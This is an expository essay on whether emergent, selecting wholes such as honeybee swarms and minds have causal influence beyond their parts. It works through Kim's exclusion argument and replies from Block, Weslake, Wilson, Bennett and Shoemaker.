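# Do Emergent Systems That Select Have Causal Influence Beyond That of Their Parts?

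## The question and the terms it uses

Organisms, brains, insect colonies and evolving populations are made of smaller parts, and each seems to select, meaning that several things could happen, one of them does, and the parts then behave accordingly. Since the nineteenth century, philosophers and scientists have disagreed about whether such a whole has any causal influence of its own, or whether its parts, their arrangement and the laws of nature account for everything it appears to do. The disagreement belongs to the study of emergence, the idea that a whole can depend on its parts and still have features or powers that are in some way new. A honeybee swarm choosing a home is a convenient first case because biologists know in unusual detail what the individual bees do.

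A strong honey bee colony divides in late spring or early summer. The queen leaves with about half the workers, and the swarm of up to 10,000 bees hangs from a branch while a few hundred scouts look for a hollow tree. According to Seeley, Visscher and Passino's *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* (*American Scientist*, 2006), a scout who has found a cavity flies back and performs a waggle dance, a repeated circuit whose angle and length give the direction and distance of the site. Her first dance may run to 100 circuits or more for an excellent site, but only about a dozen for a mediocre one. Each time she revisits the site and returns, she dances about 15 fewer circuits, until she stops. A bee who starts at 90 circuits therefore dances 315 in all, compared with 45 for a bee who starts at 30, so a threefold difference at the start becomes a sevenfold difference in total. Other scouts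 follow the dances, inspect the site themselves and dance for it too if they find it good enough, so good sites attract more and more scouts while poorer sites lose theirs.

The three biologists watched one swarm in July 1997 whose scouts reported 11 sites over three days, and no site led for the first half of the process. The process ends when about 15 scouts are at one site at the same time, which means about 150 are visiting it overall. Scouts from that site then run through the cluster, press against the resting bees and vibrate their wing muscles. The resting bees shiver until their flight muscles reach 33 to 35 degrees Celsius, and the whole swarm takes off, usually an hour or more after the signal begins.

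When a swarm of bees moves to a new home, most of the bees have never visited any of the candidate sites, and most of those that have visited saw only one, according to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams* (2020). Hardly any bee can compare the sites, so it seems natural to say that the swarm chose one and that its choice sent the bees there. Yet every step consists of one bee doing something to another bee, or to herself. The question is whether the swarm's choice did anything that the scouts, their signals and their arrangement did not.

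### Levels, parts and wholes

The question presupposes levels. Davies (2013), in *Biological Mechanisms, Emergence, and Some Reflections on the Neuroscientific Account*, takes over the philosopher William Wimsatt's definition, on which levels are divisions of matter such that the wholes at one level serve as parts at the next. Molecules are parts of cells, cells of bees, bees of swarms. Variables can belong to levels too. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* (2018) treats the colony as a single chooser, and its model of the choice follows no individual bee. It tracks only *x*ᵢ, the share of bees committed to site *i*, and *x*ᵤ, the share committed to none:

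d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = γᵢ*x*ᵤ − αᵢ*x*ᵢ + ρᵢ*x*ᵤ*x*ᵢ − Σⱼ βⱼᵢ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ

The γ term represents uncommitted bees discovering the site on their own, the α term represents bees giving it up, and the ρ term represents recruitment by dancing. The final sum represents stop signals, which scouts deliver to dancers for rival sites to make those dancers uncommitted again. The colony decides when one site's share of the bees reaches the quorum.

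Many different arrangements of bees can produce the same share of support. If 90 of 300 scouts favour a site, there are more than 10⁷⁸ possible sets of 90. Each state of the bees that gives the swarm this share is a realizer of it, and one state of the swarm may have any number of realizers. But each state of the bees fixes the state of the swarm. Philosophers say that the swarm supervenes on its bees, meaning that the swarm cannot differ in any respect unless the bees, or their arrangement, differ too. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim, the best-known critic of emergence, states the general version for physical systems, which is that two systems with the same basic particles, properties and relations share all their other properties. In *Making Sense of Emergence*, Kim (1999) expects most emergentists to agree. Supervenience is a claim about which states occur together, and it leaves open which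 of them are causes.

Causal closure is the further claim that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, or that physical causes fix its chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* sorts theories of emergence by whether they respect closure. Theories of weak emergence respect it, since they hold that the whole has a distinctive set of powers but that its base also has each of them. Theories of strong emergence reject closure and hold that the whole has at least one power its base lacks. Kim argues that if the base is sufficient for an effect, a higher-level property distinct from that base contributes nothing further to causing it.

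Many writers on this question go wrong over the word "parts", and so over what counts as the base. Kim's example is a vase with a mass of one kilogram. If it falls out of a window, it pushes air molecules aside because of a mass that no smaller part of it has, so the vase has causal powers that none of its parts has. This is consistent with the view that the parts do all the causing, because all the parts together, joined as they are, have a mass of exactly one kilogram. Similarly, several hundred scouts in the right places can move 10,000 bees to a tree, though no single scout can.

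"The parts" can mean the parts taken one by one or their complete state, which includes the properties of all of them together with their arrangement and relations. Davies holds that new causal powers arise whenever things come together into organised collectives, and challenges doubters to explain away the ability of living cells to do what their molecules cannot do "in other circumstances". This is a fair challenge to someone who looks only at isolated molecules. But a defender of the parts can reply that molecules arranged as they are in a living cell can do what the cell does. The interesting dispute is whether a system has causal influence beyond that of the complete state of its parts.

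Downward causation is causation from a higher-level state or variable to a lower-level one, as when the swarm's choice supposedly makes individual bees shiver. Umerez (2016), in *Biological Organization from a Hierarchical Perspective*, reports widespread opposition to the notion, even from people who are not strict reductionists. Some of the opposition concerns timing. If a whole is supposed to change the parts that make it up at that same moment, the account looks circular, and Kim doubts that anyone can make sense of it. If the whole's state now affects its parts a little later, the account is not circular. The swarm example avoids this problem because the quorum forms well before the bees fly.

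A related, weaker notion is a constraint, which is a condition that limits how the parts can move or change. In *Downward Causation*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen (1995) gives the example of a snow crystal. Once the crystal has its shape, a water molecule in it can sit only where that shape allows.

### Three things called selection

In its broadest sense, selection is any process that keeps or enacts some alternatives and drops the rest. *Variations in Variation and Selection* (Bickhard and Campbell, 2003) extends the idea from evolution to perception, science and the self-organization of matter. This broad definition is useful for some purposes, but it gives one name to processes that have little in common causally.

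In differential survival, variants in a population leave different numbers of descendants, and the population's composition shifts over generations. Nothing in the population needs to register or compare the alternatives. When an organism or a group chooses, by contrast, one system responds to several options and acts on one of them within seconds or days, using the parts it already had.

Selection can also mean physical settling. Heylighen describes a snow crystal as a system with several states that it can enter and then not leave, called attractors in dynamics. The properties of water fix the crystal's sixfold symmetry, but small disturbances determine which of the countless sixfold shapes it takes. Heylighen applies the same principle to the genetic code and to the adoption of standard units of measurement. Yet a crystal has no descendants to inherit its shape, and it does not respond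 to options. Heylighen also says that the molecules do not determine the shape. The general laws of water do leave it open, but the example does not show whether the exact positions and motions of every molecule in the crystal and the surrounding air also leave it open.

A swarm's choice involves two of these processes. Seeley and colleagues built a mathematical model of the choice and varied the bees' habits one at a time. A small quorum gave fast but often bad decisions, and a large one gave slow, accurate decisions. The best compromise was 15 to 20 bees, compared with 10 to 20 in real swarms. When they varied how quickly scouts shorten their dances, speed and accuracy were well balanced when scouts dropped 15 to 20 circuits per visit. Real scouts drop about 15. They conclude that natural selection has tuned the scouts' behaviour. The match between the model and real swarms is indirect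 evidence, since nobody observed the tuning. If the conclusion is right, differential survival in the past set the rules by which a swarm chooses today.

### Three senses of added influence

The claim that the swarm's choice made the bees fly to the oak could mean at least three things, and people who argue about it often mean different ones.

It could mean that the swarm has extra influence in the strong sense. The complete state of the bees and their surroundings when the quorum forms, together with the laws that hold for bees, cells and molecules everywhere else, implies an outcome or the chance of one. The strong claim is that the actual outcome, or its chance, differs from this because of the state of the whole. The restriction to laws that hold everywhere else matters because of the view held by C. D. Broad, the British philosopher who gave emergentism its most developed form in 1925.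 Broad believed that the arrangement of the parts completely determines what a whole is like, but that nobody could deduce the properties of an emergent whole from its parts "in isolation or in other wholes", because special laws apply to wholes of that form. If these special laws are counted among the ordinary laws of the parts, the strong claim becomes trivially false, and Broad's view is ruled out without any argument against it.

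A more modest speaker means only that the choice made a difference. If the quorum had formed at the maple, the bees would have flown there, but if fifteen other scouts had made up the quorum at the oak, the bees would still have flown to the oak. Where the bees go thus depends on the state of the swarm and hardly at all on which scouts produce that state. This can be true even if the individual bees completely determine the state of the swarm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that defenders of weak emergence commonly argue in this way that a whole can be distinctively effective without having any power that its base lacks. Butterfield (2011), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, similarly describes laws and causation at higher levels as able to "ride free" of reductions to lower ones.

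Wholes have historical influence if earlier selection among them helps explain why parts of this kind, in this arrangement, are present now. If Seeley and colleagues are right, a scout shortens her dance at the rate she does because past swarms whose scouts did so fared better than others. Past swarms then help explain her behaviour, whether or not the present swarm affects her.

One of these claims can be true where another is false. A snow crystal's shape makes a difference to where the next molecule can settle, although the crystal did not descend from crystals that underwent selection. A honeybee alone in a laboratory cage still has habits shaped by selection among past colonies, although no colony is present to influence her. One can also accept that wholes make differences and have histories while denying that they ever change what the complete state of the parts would have produced.

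In *Downward Causation*, the economist Geoffrey Hodgson accepts that institutions reshape people's habits and preferences but rules out any social force that overrides the causal processes within and between individuals. He takes this restriction from the neuroscientist Roger Sperry, who wrote in 1991 that higher-level phenomena "do not disrupt or intervene in" the causal relations among components. *Levels, Emergence, and Three Versions of Downward Causation* (Emmeche, Køppe and Stjernfelt, 2000) also holds that a strong version of downward causation conflicts with contemporary science, though according to Hodgson it allows higher-level entities to act as constraining conditions. Hodgson later stopped using the word "causation" for such cases, preferring "reconstitutive downward effects", but did not change his account of what institutions do. Some of the disagreement is therefore about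 vocabulary, but the disagreement over the strong sense is substantive, because anyone who accepts that sense must give up causal closure.

### A short history

Samuel Alexander wrote in 1920 that life is a new quality with "special laws of behavior", which the investigator must simply accept. The biologist C. Lloyd Morgan, a leading emergentist of the same period, held that once life is present, physical events run a course "different from what it would have been if life had been absent". This sounds like the strong claim but is also true on the modest one, because, given supervenience, life could be absent only if the parts or their arrangement were different. That may be why readers disagree about Lloyd Morgan. Kim reads the passage as a plain statement of downward causation, whereas Sperry (1980), in *Mind-Brain Interaction*, counts Lloyd Morgan among the emergentists who denied that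 mental qualities act directly on neurons. Emergentism lost ground when quantum chemistry and molecular biology began to explain what emergentists had called inexplicable. Sperry returned to the theme in 1964, while preparing a lecture on the evolution of the brain, and concluded that emergent mental powers must exert downward control over the brain's electrical activity. Ten years later, the psychologist Donald Campbell coined the phrase "downward causation" (Information Philosopher, *Downward Causation*). Campbell (1974), in *'Downward Causation' in Hierarchically Organised Biological Systems*, applied it to evolution, using the jaws of termites and ants as an example of what selection at a higher level can explain.

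### Why the answer matters for minds

If wholes add nothing in any sense to their parts, mental states may have no effects, a view known as epiphenomenalism. On this view, neurons make a person pull her hand away or get out of a chair, and her pain or her decision to stand up merely accompanies their activity. Sperry recalls that at a 1964 conference the neurophysiologist John Eccles asked why we have to be conscious at all, since the activity of neuronal circuits could in principle explain everything we do. Alexander ridiculed epiphenomenalism as supposing a kind of nobility that lives off the work of its inferiors and is kept for show, and added that anything so useless would surely be abolished in time. However, natural selection cannot remove a useless accompaniment if it comes inseparably with a useful brain process.

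What a mind needs to escape this fate depends on which sense of influence is meant. For ordinary purposes, making a difference may well be enough. If she had decided to stay seated, she would have stayed seated, and this can be true even if her neurons fix what she decides. In 1980 Sperry seemed to want more, and rejected the assumption that purely physical factors determine what the brain does. That is hard to reconcile with the 1991 statement that higher levels do not disrupt the causal relations below them, unless the complete state of the brain already fixes the conscious experience and all its effects. In that case, Sperry's conscious mind makes a difference to the neurons but has no extra influence on them in the strong sense.

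## The argument that the parts already fix every outcome

Sperry held that conscious states govern the neurons from which they arise. Kim gives the best-known argument against this idea in *Making Sense of Emergence*. He argues that emergent properties, if there are any, cause nothing that their bases do not already cause.

Kim calls a property emergent if it supervenes on its base but cannot be reduced to it. To reduce a property, one defines it by what it does and then finds what does it. A gene, for instance, is whatever transmits characteristics from parents to offspring. Biologists found that DNA does this and worked out how, which fully explains why an organism with such DNA has genes. Kim thinks the early emergentists were mostly wrong to offer chemical and biological properties as examples of emergence, and that the best remaining candidate is the felt quality of experience. The argument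 is therefore easiest to follow with pain as the example.

### Why an emergent property must act downward

Suppose that a burn causes pain (*M*), and the pain gives a person the desire to get away (*M*′). The pain arises from a neural state *P*, and the desire from a neural state *P*′. We could explain the desire by saying that the pain caused it, or by saying that *P*′ is present and guarantees the desire no matter what came before. Kim thinks these explanations compete unless the pain caused the desire by causing *P*′. Ordinary practice fits this view. A sculptor makes a block of marble beautiful by changing its shape and texture, and Kim (2006), in *Emergence*, adds that we take ibuprofen for a pain because getting rid of the pain means getting rid of its neural base.

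A higher-level state's earlier cause and its lower-level base may not be competing explanations of it. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, points out that someone who believes in causation at many levels expects every higher-level state to have both. But Block does not dispute the conclusion that a higher-level state *M* could cause another, *M*′, only by causing its base, *P*′. If that is right, emergent properties cannot influence only their own level, so an emergentist who gives up downward causation has to give up all causation by emergent properties.

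### Acting on one's own parts, at once or later

Sperry compared the mind to an eddy that carries drops of water, or a wheel that carries its own molecules downhill. The eddy and the wheel move their own parts, unlike the falling vase, which pushes air molecules that are not parts of it. In Kim's notation, a whole *W* has an emergent property *M* at time *t* because its parts *a*₁ to *a*ₙ have properties *P*₁ to *P*ₙ and stand in relation *R*. Sperry's comparison suggests that *W*'s having *M* causes one of these parts, *a*ⱼ, to have its property *P*ⱼ.

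If this is supposed to happen at *t* itself, Kim thinks the idea fails. Under what he calls the causal-power actuality principle, a thing can use the powers that come with a property only if it already has the property, not while something is still causing it to acquire it. If *M* makes *a*ⱼ acquire *P*ⱼ at *t*, then *a*ⱼ does not already have *P*ⱼ at *t*, so *P*ⱼ cannot help to give rise to *M* at *t*. But *M* needs *P*ⱼ as part of its base, so *W* does not have *M* and cannot cause anything by having it. If *a*ⱼ already has *P*ⱼ at *t*, *M* cannot cause *a*ⱼ to acquire it then.

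Kim finds the principle plausible but does not prove it, and he allows that someone could reject it and accept the circle. Emergentists need not reject it, however, because they do not need causation within an instant. They can say that *W*'s having *M* at *t* causes *a*ⱼ to have some new property *Q* a moment later. The later state of *a*ⱼ is not part of the base from which *M* arose, so there is no circle. Kim's example is a bird in flight, which he divides into a head, a torso, two wings and a tail. The whole bird's position and motion now help cause its tail to be somewhere else shortly afterwards. He finds this coherent and unremarkable.

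### How the base replaces the emergent property

The last step concerns this delayed kind of causation. The neural state *P* is sufficient for the pain *M*, since the pain arises from it. If the pain is a sufficient cause of the later neural state *P*′, then *P* is sufficient for *P*′ as well, which leaves no obvious reason to mention the pain in explaining *P*′. Kim rejects the reply that *P* causes *M*, which then causes *P*′, as a spark causes a fire that causes smoke. He argues that the pain arises from *P* without being its effect, and notes that Lloyd Morgan also denied that emergence was a kind of causation. Kim later added that there is little reason to posit a causal path from pain to a moving hand separate from the path through the nerves.

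So far the argument has shown only that *P* is sufficient, so *M* may also be a cause. In 1999 Kim responded by asking why *P* could not be the only cause, leaving his opponents to find a reason for keeping *M*. To rule *M* out, he needs the exclusion principle. In his 2005 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem*, no event has more than one sufficient cause at a given time except in genuine cases of overdetermination. People defend the principle partly by appeal to simplicity and partly by picturing causation as work, so that a second cause has nothing left to do once the first has produced the whole effect. Block thinks this picture is misleading because, if there are causal laws at several levels, each may specify a sufficient cause of the same event, and these causes cannot be added up like two workers' contributions to a job.

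Kim also says that the conclusion would be the same if causes were difference-makers, meaning conditions without which the effect would not have happened. This is doubtful, because the swarm would have flown to the oak whichever fifteen scouts had formed the quorum there. It is therefore the exact state of the bees that may not qualify as the cause in this sense. The step from *M* to *P* is secure if causes are sufficient conditions, but much less secure if they are difference-makers.

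### What Kim concedes to wholes

In a note to the 1999 paper, Kim says that complex systems "obviously can bring new causal powers into the world", and that these are not the powers of simpler systems. They come from what he calls micro-based properties. A system has a micro-based property when it has parts of certain kinds, with certain properties, in certain relations. Kim counts these properties as part of the base, from which further properties may or may not emerge. He says that readers may take his argument to apply only to consciousness and the other standard examples of emergence.

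The quorum in a honeybee swarm looks like a micro-based property, because it is just some bees in certain places. Kim can therefore agree that the quorum made the swarm fly. He would deny only that some further state of the swarm also made it fly. In *Emergence and Reflexive Downward*, Symons answers Kim by characterizing emergent properties by how structural relations affect the powers of the parts. But Kim's base already includes the relation *R*, so this answer adds nothing to the complete state of the parts unless the relations change the parts' powers in a way that the ordinary laws do not cover.

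Kim adopts a causal inheritance principle, on which each instance of a property defined by what it does has exactly the causal powers of whatever realizes it on that occasion. He argues that such properties are of little use to science. If their realizers differ causally, they are too mixed a group to figure in laws, and if they don't differ, there is no reason to count them as more than one realizer. This overlooks that realizers can differ in some effects and share others. Two sets of scouts can differ in many of their effects, such as which resting bee feels whose vibrations, and still be alike in sending the swarm to the oak, which is the only similarity a law about quorums needs.

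Kim's last concession is that we can give downward causal explanations without any downward causation in the world. These explanations describe a cause in higher-level terms and its effect in lower-level ones. They are possible if we treat levels as levels of description, so that "the swarm chose the oak" and a full list of what each bee did describe the same cause. Kim suggests that such explanations may be all we should care about.

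### Four claims that cannot all be true

Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, turns the dispute into a choice among four claims that are inconsistent with one another:

- **Non-Reductionism:** mental properties are distinct from physical properties, although the physical ones necessitate them.
- **Completeness:** every event has a complete causal explanation in terms of physical properties.
- **Mental Causation:** some events have causal explanations in terms of mental properties.
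- **Exclusion:** an event with a complete causal explanation in terms of one set of properties has none in terms of any others.

Completeness serves as causal closure here. Exclusion needs an exception for causal chains, since otherwise a spark could not cause smoke by causing a fire. Each main school accepts three of the four claims and rejects the other.

| School | Claim it gives up | What it says about the pain |
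|---|---|---|
| Reductionism | Non-Reductionism | The pain is the neural state, and causes whatever that state causes |
| Interactionist dualism, strong emergentism | Completeness | The neural state is not enough without the pain |
| Epiphenomenalism | Mental Causation | The neural state does everything, and the pain does nothing |
| Compatibilism | Exclusion | The neural state is enough, and the pain is a cause as well |

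Kim does not fit neatly into one row. He is a reductionist about every property that we can define by its causal role, but he leans towards thinking that we cannot define the felt quality of pain this way. If we cannot, his own argument implies that this quality has no effects.

The same choice arises for swarms and cells if we replace "mental" with "higher-level". Weslake notes that people pose the problem with physics, biology or neuroscience as the complete science. Weslake also points out that Kim's diagrams assume the state that fixes *M* is the same state that suffices for *M*'s supposed effect. This assumption is often false. Whether a swarm has chosen the best of eleven sites depends partly on the condition of the other ten cavities, but the scouts' signals are enough to make the swarm take off whatever those cavities are like. Properties of this kind are harder to defend as causes,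 because they can vary while the sufficient cause stays the same.

### Two sufficient causes at once

An event can have two sufficient causes. Lightning may strike a house just as someone drops a lit match in the rubbish, and either would have burned the house down. Perhaps the pain and the neural state are both sufficient in this way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Kim's objection that such coincidences are rare, whereas people act for reasons hundreds of times a day. But the pain and its neural base are not independent of each other, unlike the lightning and the match, so their occurring together is not a coincidence. Similarly, it is no coincidence that a boxer's knuckles hit a punching bag when his fist does.

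Kim's second objection is that if the pain is sufficient by itself, it should still have its effect when the physical cause is missing. A physical event would then have no physical cause, which violates closure. Block replies with the example of Cain strangling Abel. If both brothers had eaten food made of different molecules of the same types for ten years, different molecules would have been involved in the strangling, but Abel would still have died. So when one physical realizer is removed, another may take its place, and closure holds. Kim assumes that no alternative realizer was available, and Block says Kim needs to give a reason for this assumption.

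Kim raises a third objection that is harder to answer. Emergentists promised that the whole would contribute something distinctive, but if the effect always has a sufficient physical cause as well, then a physical cause contributes whatever the whole does. Harmless overdetermination lets the whole count as a cause, but not change anything that the base would have produced.

Whether a pain and its physical base can both be causes depends on what causation is. Goff (2011), in a review of the essay collection *Emergence in Mind*, discusses a point by Timothy O'Connor and John Ross Churchill. If causation consists in certain regularities or in facts about what would have happened otherwise, both can easily be causes, since nothing has to be added to the world to make the pain one. The two compete only if causing an effect means producing it in a sense that cannot be reduced to such facts. Kim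 holds that human agency requires this productive kind of causation. Russo objects that mental events lead to bodily movements by double prevention, in which the cause removes something that was blocking the effect. If productive causation cannot pass through an absence, the neural events that start this process do not produce the movement either, and Kim cannot use production to favour them over the pain.

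### Whether causation would drain away

If neural causes exclude mental ones, then chemical causes should exclude neural ones, and so on down to the particles of physics. Block considers the possibility that there is no last level. He cites physicists who suspect that particles now thought elementary have smaller constituents, and he treats endless division as an open question. If matter does divide endlessly, and each level has its base in a lower one, then lower-level causes exclude the causes at every level, and nothing causes anything. Block imagines a tobacco company's lawyer arguing that nobody knows whether cancer ever causes death, because physicists have not settled whether there is a bottom level. He blames the exclusion principle for the absurdity of this argument.

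This is more than an appeal to a remote possibility, because physicists do investigate the divisibility of matter. The claim that cancer causes nothing if the world began five seconds ago, by contrast, rests on a sceptic's fantasy. Our reasons for believing that cancer kills also do not depend on there being smallest particles.

Kim first answered that the argument applies only to the mind. A pain and its neural base are properties of the same person and therefore compete as causes, whereas a table and its parts are different things. A 10 kg table makes a scale read 10 kg, which neither its 6 kg top nor its 4 kg pedestal can do alone. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reply that the top and the pedestal can do it together, and that the scale does not read 20 kg when the table and its parts all sit on it. This reply seems right, because the table, like the vase,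 competes with the complete state of its parts.

Kim answered Block in *Blocking Causal Drainage and Other Maintenance Chores with Mental Causation* (2003), and by 2005 he held that the structural property of a whole is identical with the properties and relations of its parts. If the table's weight is the weight of its parts taken together, its causal power cannot drain down to them, however many levels there are. Critics object that a bicycle remains the same bicycle when it gets a new tyre, so it cannot be identical with its parts. But Kim may need only the weaker claim that the bicycle's state at a given time is the state of its parts at that time. Block's objection does count against anyone who accepts the exclusion principle and thinks that every whole has a state distinct from its base, but it doesn't support the idea that wholes change what their parts would have done.

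### One event with two properties

In *Emergence and Downward Causation*, Macdonald and Macdonald (2010) try to identify instances of mental properties with instances of physical properties without reducing the mental properties to physical ones. Being red and being coloured are different properties, but a red ball needs nothing more to be coloured, so one instance is an instance of both. They think pain and its neural base are related in a similar way, so that a single event is an instance of both properties. That event is the only cause of *P*′, so *P*′ is not overdetermined, and the event is a pain, so pains have effects. The two properties still differ, because other pains are instances of other physical properties.

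Goff is not persuaded, because events seem to cause what they do in virtue of some of their properties and not others. A heavy green pear tips a scale because of its weight, not its colour. We can then ask whether the event caused *P*′ in virtue of being a pain or of being an instance of *P*, and these two explanations compete just as the two causes did. Macdonald and Macdonald treat this as a separate problem about which properties explain an effect. Even if they can solve it, they have not found a whole that acts on its parts. They accept closure and say that "at the level of instances, the world is flat", so no higher-level event acts on a lower-level one.

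### Giving up the exclusion principle

The compatibilist can also attack the exclusion principle, as Weslake does using James Woodward's theory that a cause is something one could intervene on to change the effect. If *P* necessitates *M*, nobody could change *M* while holding *P* fixed, so it is unreasonable to require that *M* make a difference when *P* is fixed. We should hold fixed only the other causes that can vary independently of *M*. On this view, *M* and *P* can both cause *P*′, and the exclusion principle is false.

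This defence does not work for every kind of whole. Weslake shows that it fails for a dualist, who thinks that the physical state does not strictly necessitate the mental one. It then makes sense to consider changing the mental state while holding the physical state fixed, and Completeness implies that nothing else would change as a result. The defence also fails for a strong emergentist who says that only a special law of nature connects the whole's state to its base. Rejecting exclusion therefore protects difference-making influence but does not support extra influence in the strong sense.

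Some compatibilists go further and say that the pain is a better candidate for the cause than its physical base, since the person would have wanted to get away even if slightly different neurons had fired. *Contrastive mental causation* argues that this could exclude the physical cause in favour of the mental one, which would conflict with closure. It proposes making causal claims relative to contrasting alternatives, so that both the mental property and its base can count as causes.

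### Why the argument needs closure

Kim argues that if *P* guarantees *M*, and *M* guarantees *P*′, then *P* guarantees *P*′. This follows by logic alone, but the guarantees themselves depend on laws, which might include special ones of the kind Broad believed in. For example, neurons might obey ordinary electrochemistry except when they sustain a pain, when a further law makes a certain neuron fire. *P* would still guarantee the firing, because it guarantees the pain. But under ordinary electrochemistry that neuron would have stayed silent, so the pain would have extra influence in the strong sense. Kim could reply that the further law can be stated in terms of *P* instead of the pain. Even so, the laws that neurons obey everywhere else would not account for the firing.

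Closure, understood as a claim about those ordinary laws, rules this case out. Given closure, an argument from principle can show that a state distinct from its base never changes what the base would have produced, but it cannot show that closure is true. Whether the matter in a brain or a swarm moves only as it would under the laws that hold elsewhere is an empirical question. The usual support for closure comes from conservation laws and the success of neuroscience. Weslake assumes closure without defending it, and says that getting from the success of fundamental physics to a complete causal model of the kind the argument requires takes a further inference. The argument also takes *P* as given, so it has no bearing on historical influence, such as whether past swarms explain why scouts now have the habits they do.

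## What it would take for a whole to have a new causal power

Closure could turn out to be false, so it helps to know what a whole would have to do to violate it. The philosopher Jessica Wilson worked this out in *Metaphysical Emergence* (2021). According to her summary in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence* (2024), a whole can depend on its parts and still have its own causal role in only two ways, and only one of them conflicts with closure.

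Wilson compares the powers of the whole with the powers of its base on a single occasion. The base is a feature of the entire configuration of parts, not of any one part. A power, in her sense, is just what having a feature contributes to an effect in given circumstances. A magnet attracts pins because it is magnetic and falls when dropped because it has mass, so the two features give it different powers.

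### Fewer powers or a new one

Suppose that a swarm is choosing between an oak and a maple, and a quorum has just formed at the oak. Let *P* be the exact state of all the bees, and let us pretend that it has only four powers:

- *a*: to make the swarm fly to the oak
- *b*: to make the resting bees warm their flight muscles
- *c*: to make one particular scout press against one particular resting bee
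- *d*: to make that resting bee warm up before her neighbour

Let *S* be the swarm's state of having a quorum at the oak. A quorum of other scouts there would also have had *a* and *b*, but perhaps not *c* and *d*, so it is natural to say that *S* has only the powers {*a*, *b*}. A whole is weakly emergent in Wilson's sense if it has some but not all of the powers of its base, and no others. It is strongly emergent if it has at least one power that its base lacks. *S* would be strongly emergent if it had {*a*, *b*, *e*}, where *e* might be the power to make a scout stop dancing for the maple when she would have carried on under the ordinary laws. *S* would still lack *c* and *d*, so a strongly emergent whole need not have every power of its base.

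If *S* had exactly the powers of *P*, it would have no causal role of its own, and if it had no powers, it would be epiphenomenal. Any other set of powers either consists of some but not all of *P*'s powers or includes a power that *P* lacks.

### How a shared power avoids double causation

Kim's argument raises the problem that the swarm's flight would have two sufficient causes, like a window hit by two rocks at once. Wilson replies that the power *a* that belongs to *S* is the same power *a* that belongs to *P*. The bees' state and the swarm's state then both cause the flight through a single power, so there is no coincidence to explain.

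Wilson thinks *S* can have a distinctive causal role because it has fewer powers than *P*. For instance, if a slightly different physical state had made her thirsty, she would still have reached for her drink. This is difference-making influence, but it isn't extra influence in the strong sense, because each power of *S* is already a power of *P*.

Some critics go further and say that {*a*, *b*} may be no more than a selective description of *P*, with no separate feature *S* to have these powers. Wilson grants that her scheme does not rule this out, but she thinks the burden of proof lies with the critics, since the sciences treat such features as real. But neither side believes that the swarm does anything the complete state of the bees would not have done.

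A further question is why some sets of powers go with a real feature and others do not. One possible explanation, mentioned in Wilson's book, is that constraints remove some of the parts' degrees of freedom. In *Author Meets Critics Session on Metaphysical Emergence*, a later reply to the philosopher Bellazzi, Wilson (2024) accepts that evolution can also be responsible. Any of four different molecules can play the role of vitamin B12 in the body, and on Bellazzi's account evolution has indirectly selected the chemical powers that matter for this role. If so, past selection explains why this group of powers matters in biology, but it does not add a power to the group.

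### Bennett's objection

Bennett (2024), in *Emergence, Exclusion, and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy*, argues that Wilson's idea of a shared power commits her to more than she admits. If two children hold hands and throw a single rock through a window, nobody thinks the breaking has two sufficient causes. But this comparison helps Wilson only if the whole and its base have numerically the same power. It isn't enough for the whole to have fewer powers than its base, because a rock has fewer powers than an iPhone, yet throwing both at a window can still give the breaking two sufficient causes. Exactly similar powers aren't enough either, since two children can throw indistinguishable rocks side by side. Wilson therefore needs powers that we can count and tell apart, like "pebbles in a bucket", although she says that talk of powers is mere shorthand.

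Bennett offers a different solution. She says two causes overdetermine an effect only if each would have produced it without the other. If *P* necessitates *S*, it makes no sense to ask what *P* would have done without *S*, so the two do not overdetermine the flight.

Wilson objects that two children might each agree to throw only if the other does. The window's breaking would then have two sufficient causes, though neither child would have thrown alone. This does not seem to refute Bennett's test, which depends on what would have happened if one child had thrown and the other had not. In that case, the child who threw would have violated the agreement but still broken the window.

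Wilson has a better objection, which is that on some views of properties and laws, even a strongly emergent whole necessarily accompanies its base. Bennett's test would then count that whole, too, as free of overdetermination, although it has a new power. The test therefore can't show whether a whole adds anything to what its base does.

In the pebble case, Wilson says that features are causes and powers are not, so the flight has two causes, *S* and *P*, whose contributions overlap. She adds that even someone who thinks causation is only regularity can treat the two contributions as the same, because they concern the same effect in the same circumstances. This does not fully answer Bennett, because it leaves open why *S* and *P* make one contribution when two similar rocks make two. The obvious answer is that *S* depends on *P*, while the rocks do not depend on each other. But Bennett's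 test relies on the same fact, so appealing to shared powers may not explain much more than the test does.

Bennett also points out that Wilson's definition cannot show that minds, or any other wholes, have powers at all. Wilson agrees, and says that showing this takes a separate argument in each case.

### What a new power costs

If the swarm has the power *e* and the complete state of its bees does not, then something happens to a scout without a sufficient physical cause, and closure is false. An emergentist can't avoid this by saying that the new power produces only other states of the swarm, because closure would make *P* sufficient for the bases of those states, and so for the states themselves.

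Wilson argues that physics could accommodate a failure of closure. Newton's second law relates force to acceleration but does not specify which forces exist, so a new force that arose only in complicated systems would not contradict it. She cites the weak nuclear interaction, which physicists posited after the decay of atomic nuclei seemed to violate conservation laws. This is good evidence that physicists would accept a new interaction if they needed one, but it is not a precedent for one that exists only in complex wholes, because the muon, which has no known parts, also decays through the weak interaction. Wilson finds little support at present for strong emergence in complex systems without minds, though she argues that some human free choices are strongly emergent.

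A well-known objection is that strong emergence collapses. The bees' state *P* gives rise to *S*, and *S* has the power *e*, so *P* seems to have *e* too, if only indirectly. One of Wilson's replies is that whether *P* has *e* depends on which interactions we count. *P* lacks *e* if we count only the physical ones, but has it if we also count the new interaction that comes with *S*. This seems right, and it matches the strong claim's restriction to laws that hold everywhere else.

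### Powers that parts show only in combination

We can also describe such a case by giving the new power to the parts. Shoemaker (2002), in *Kim on Emergence*, supposes that the smallest physical things have "micro-latent" powers, which they exercise only when they combine in certain special ways. Their "micro-manifest" powers account for what they do the rest of the time. So a molecule might have a power for billions of years and exercise it only once it became part of a brain. Shoemaker sees no problem with such a whole affecting its own parts a little later.

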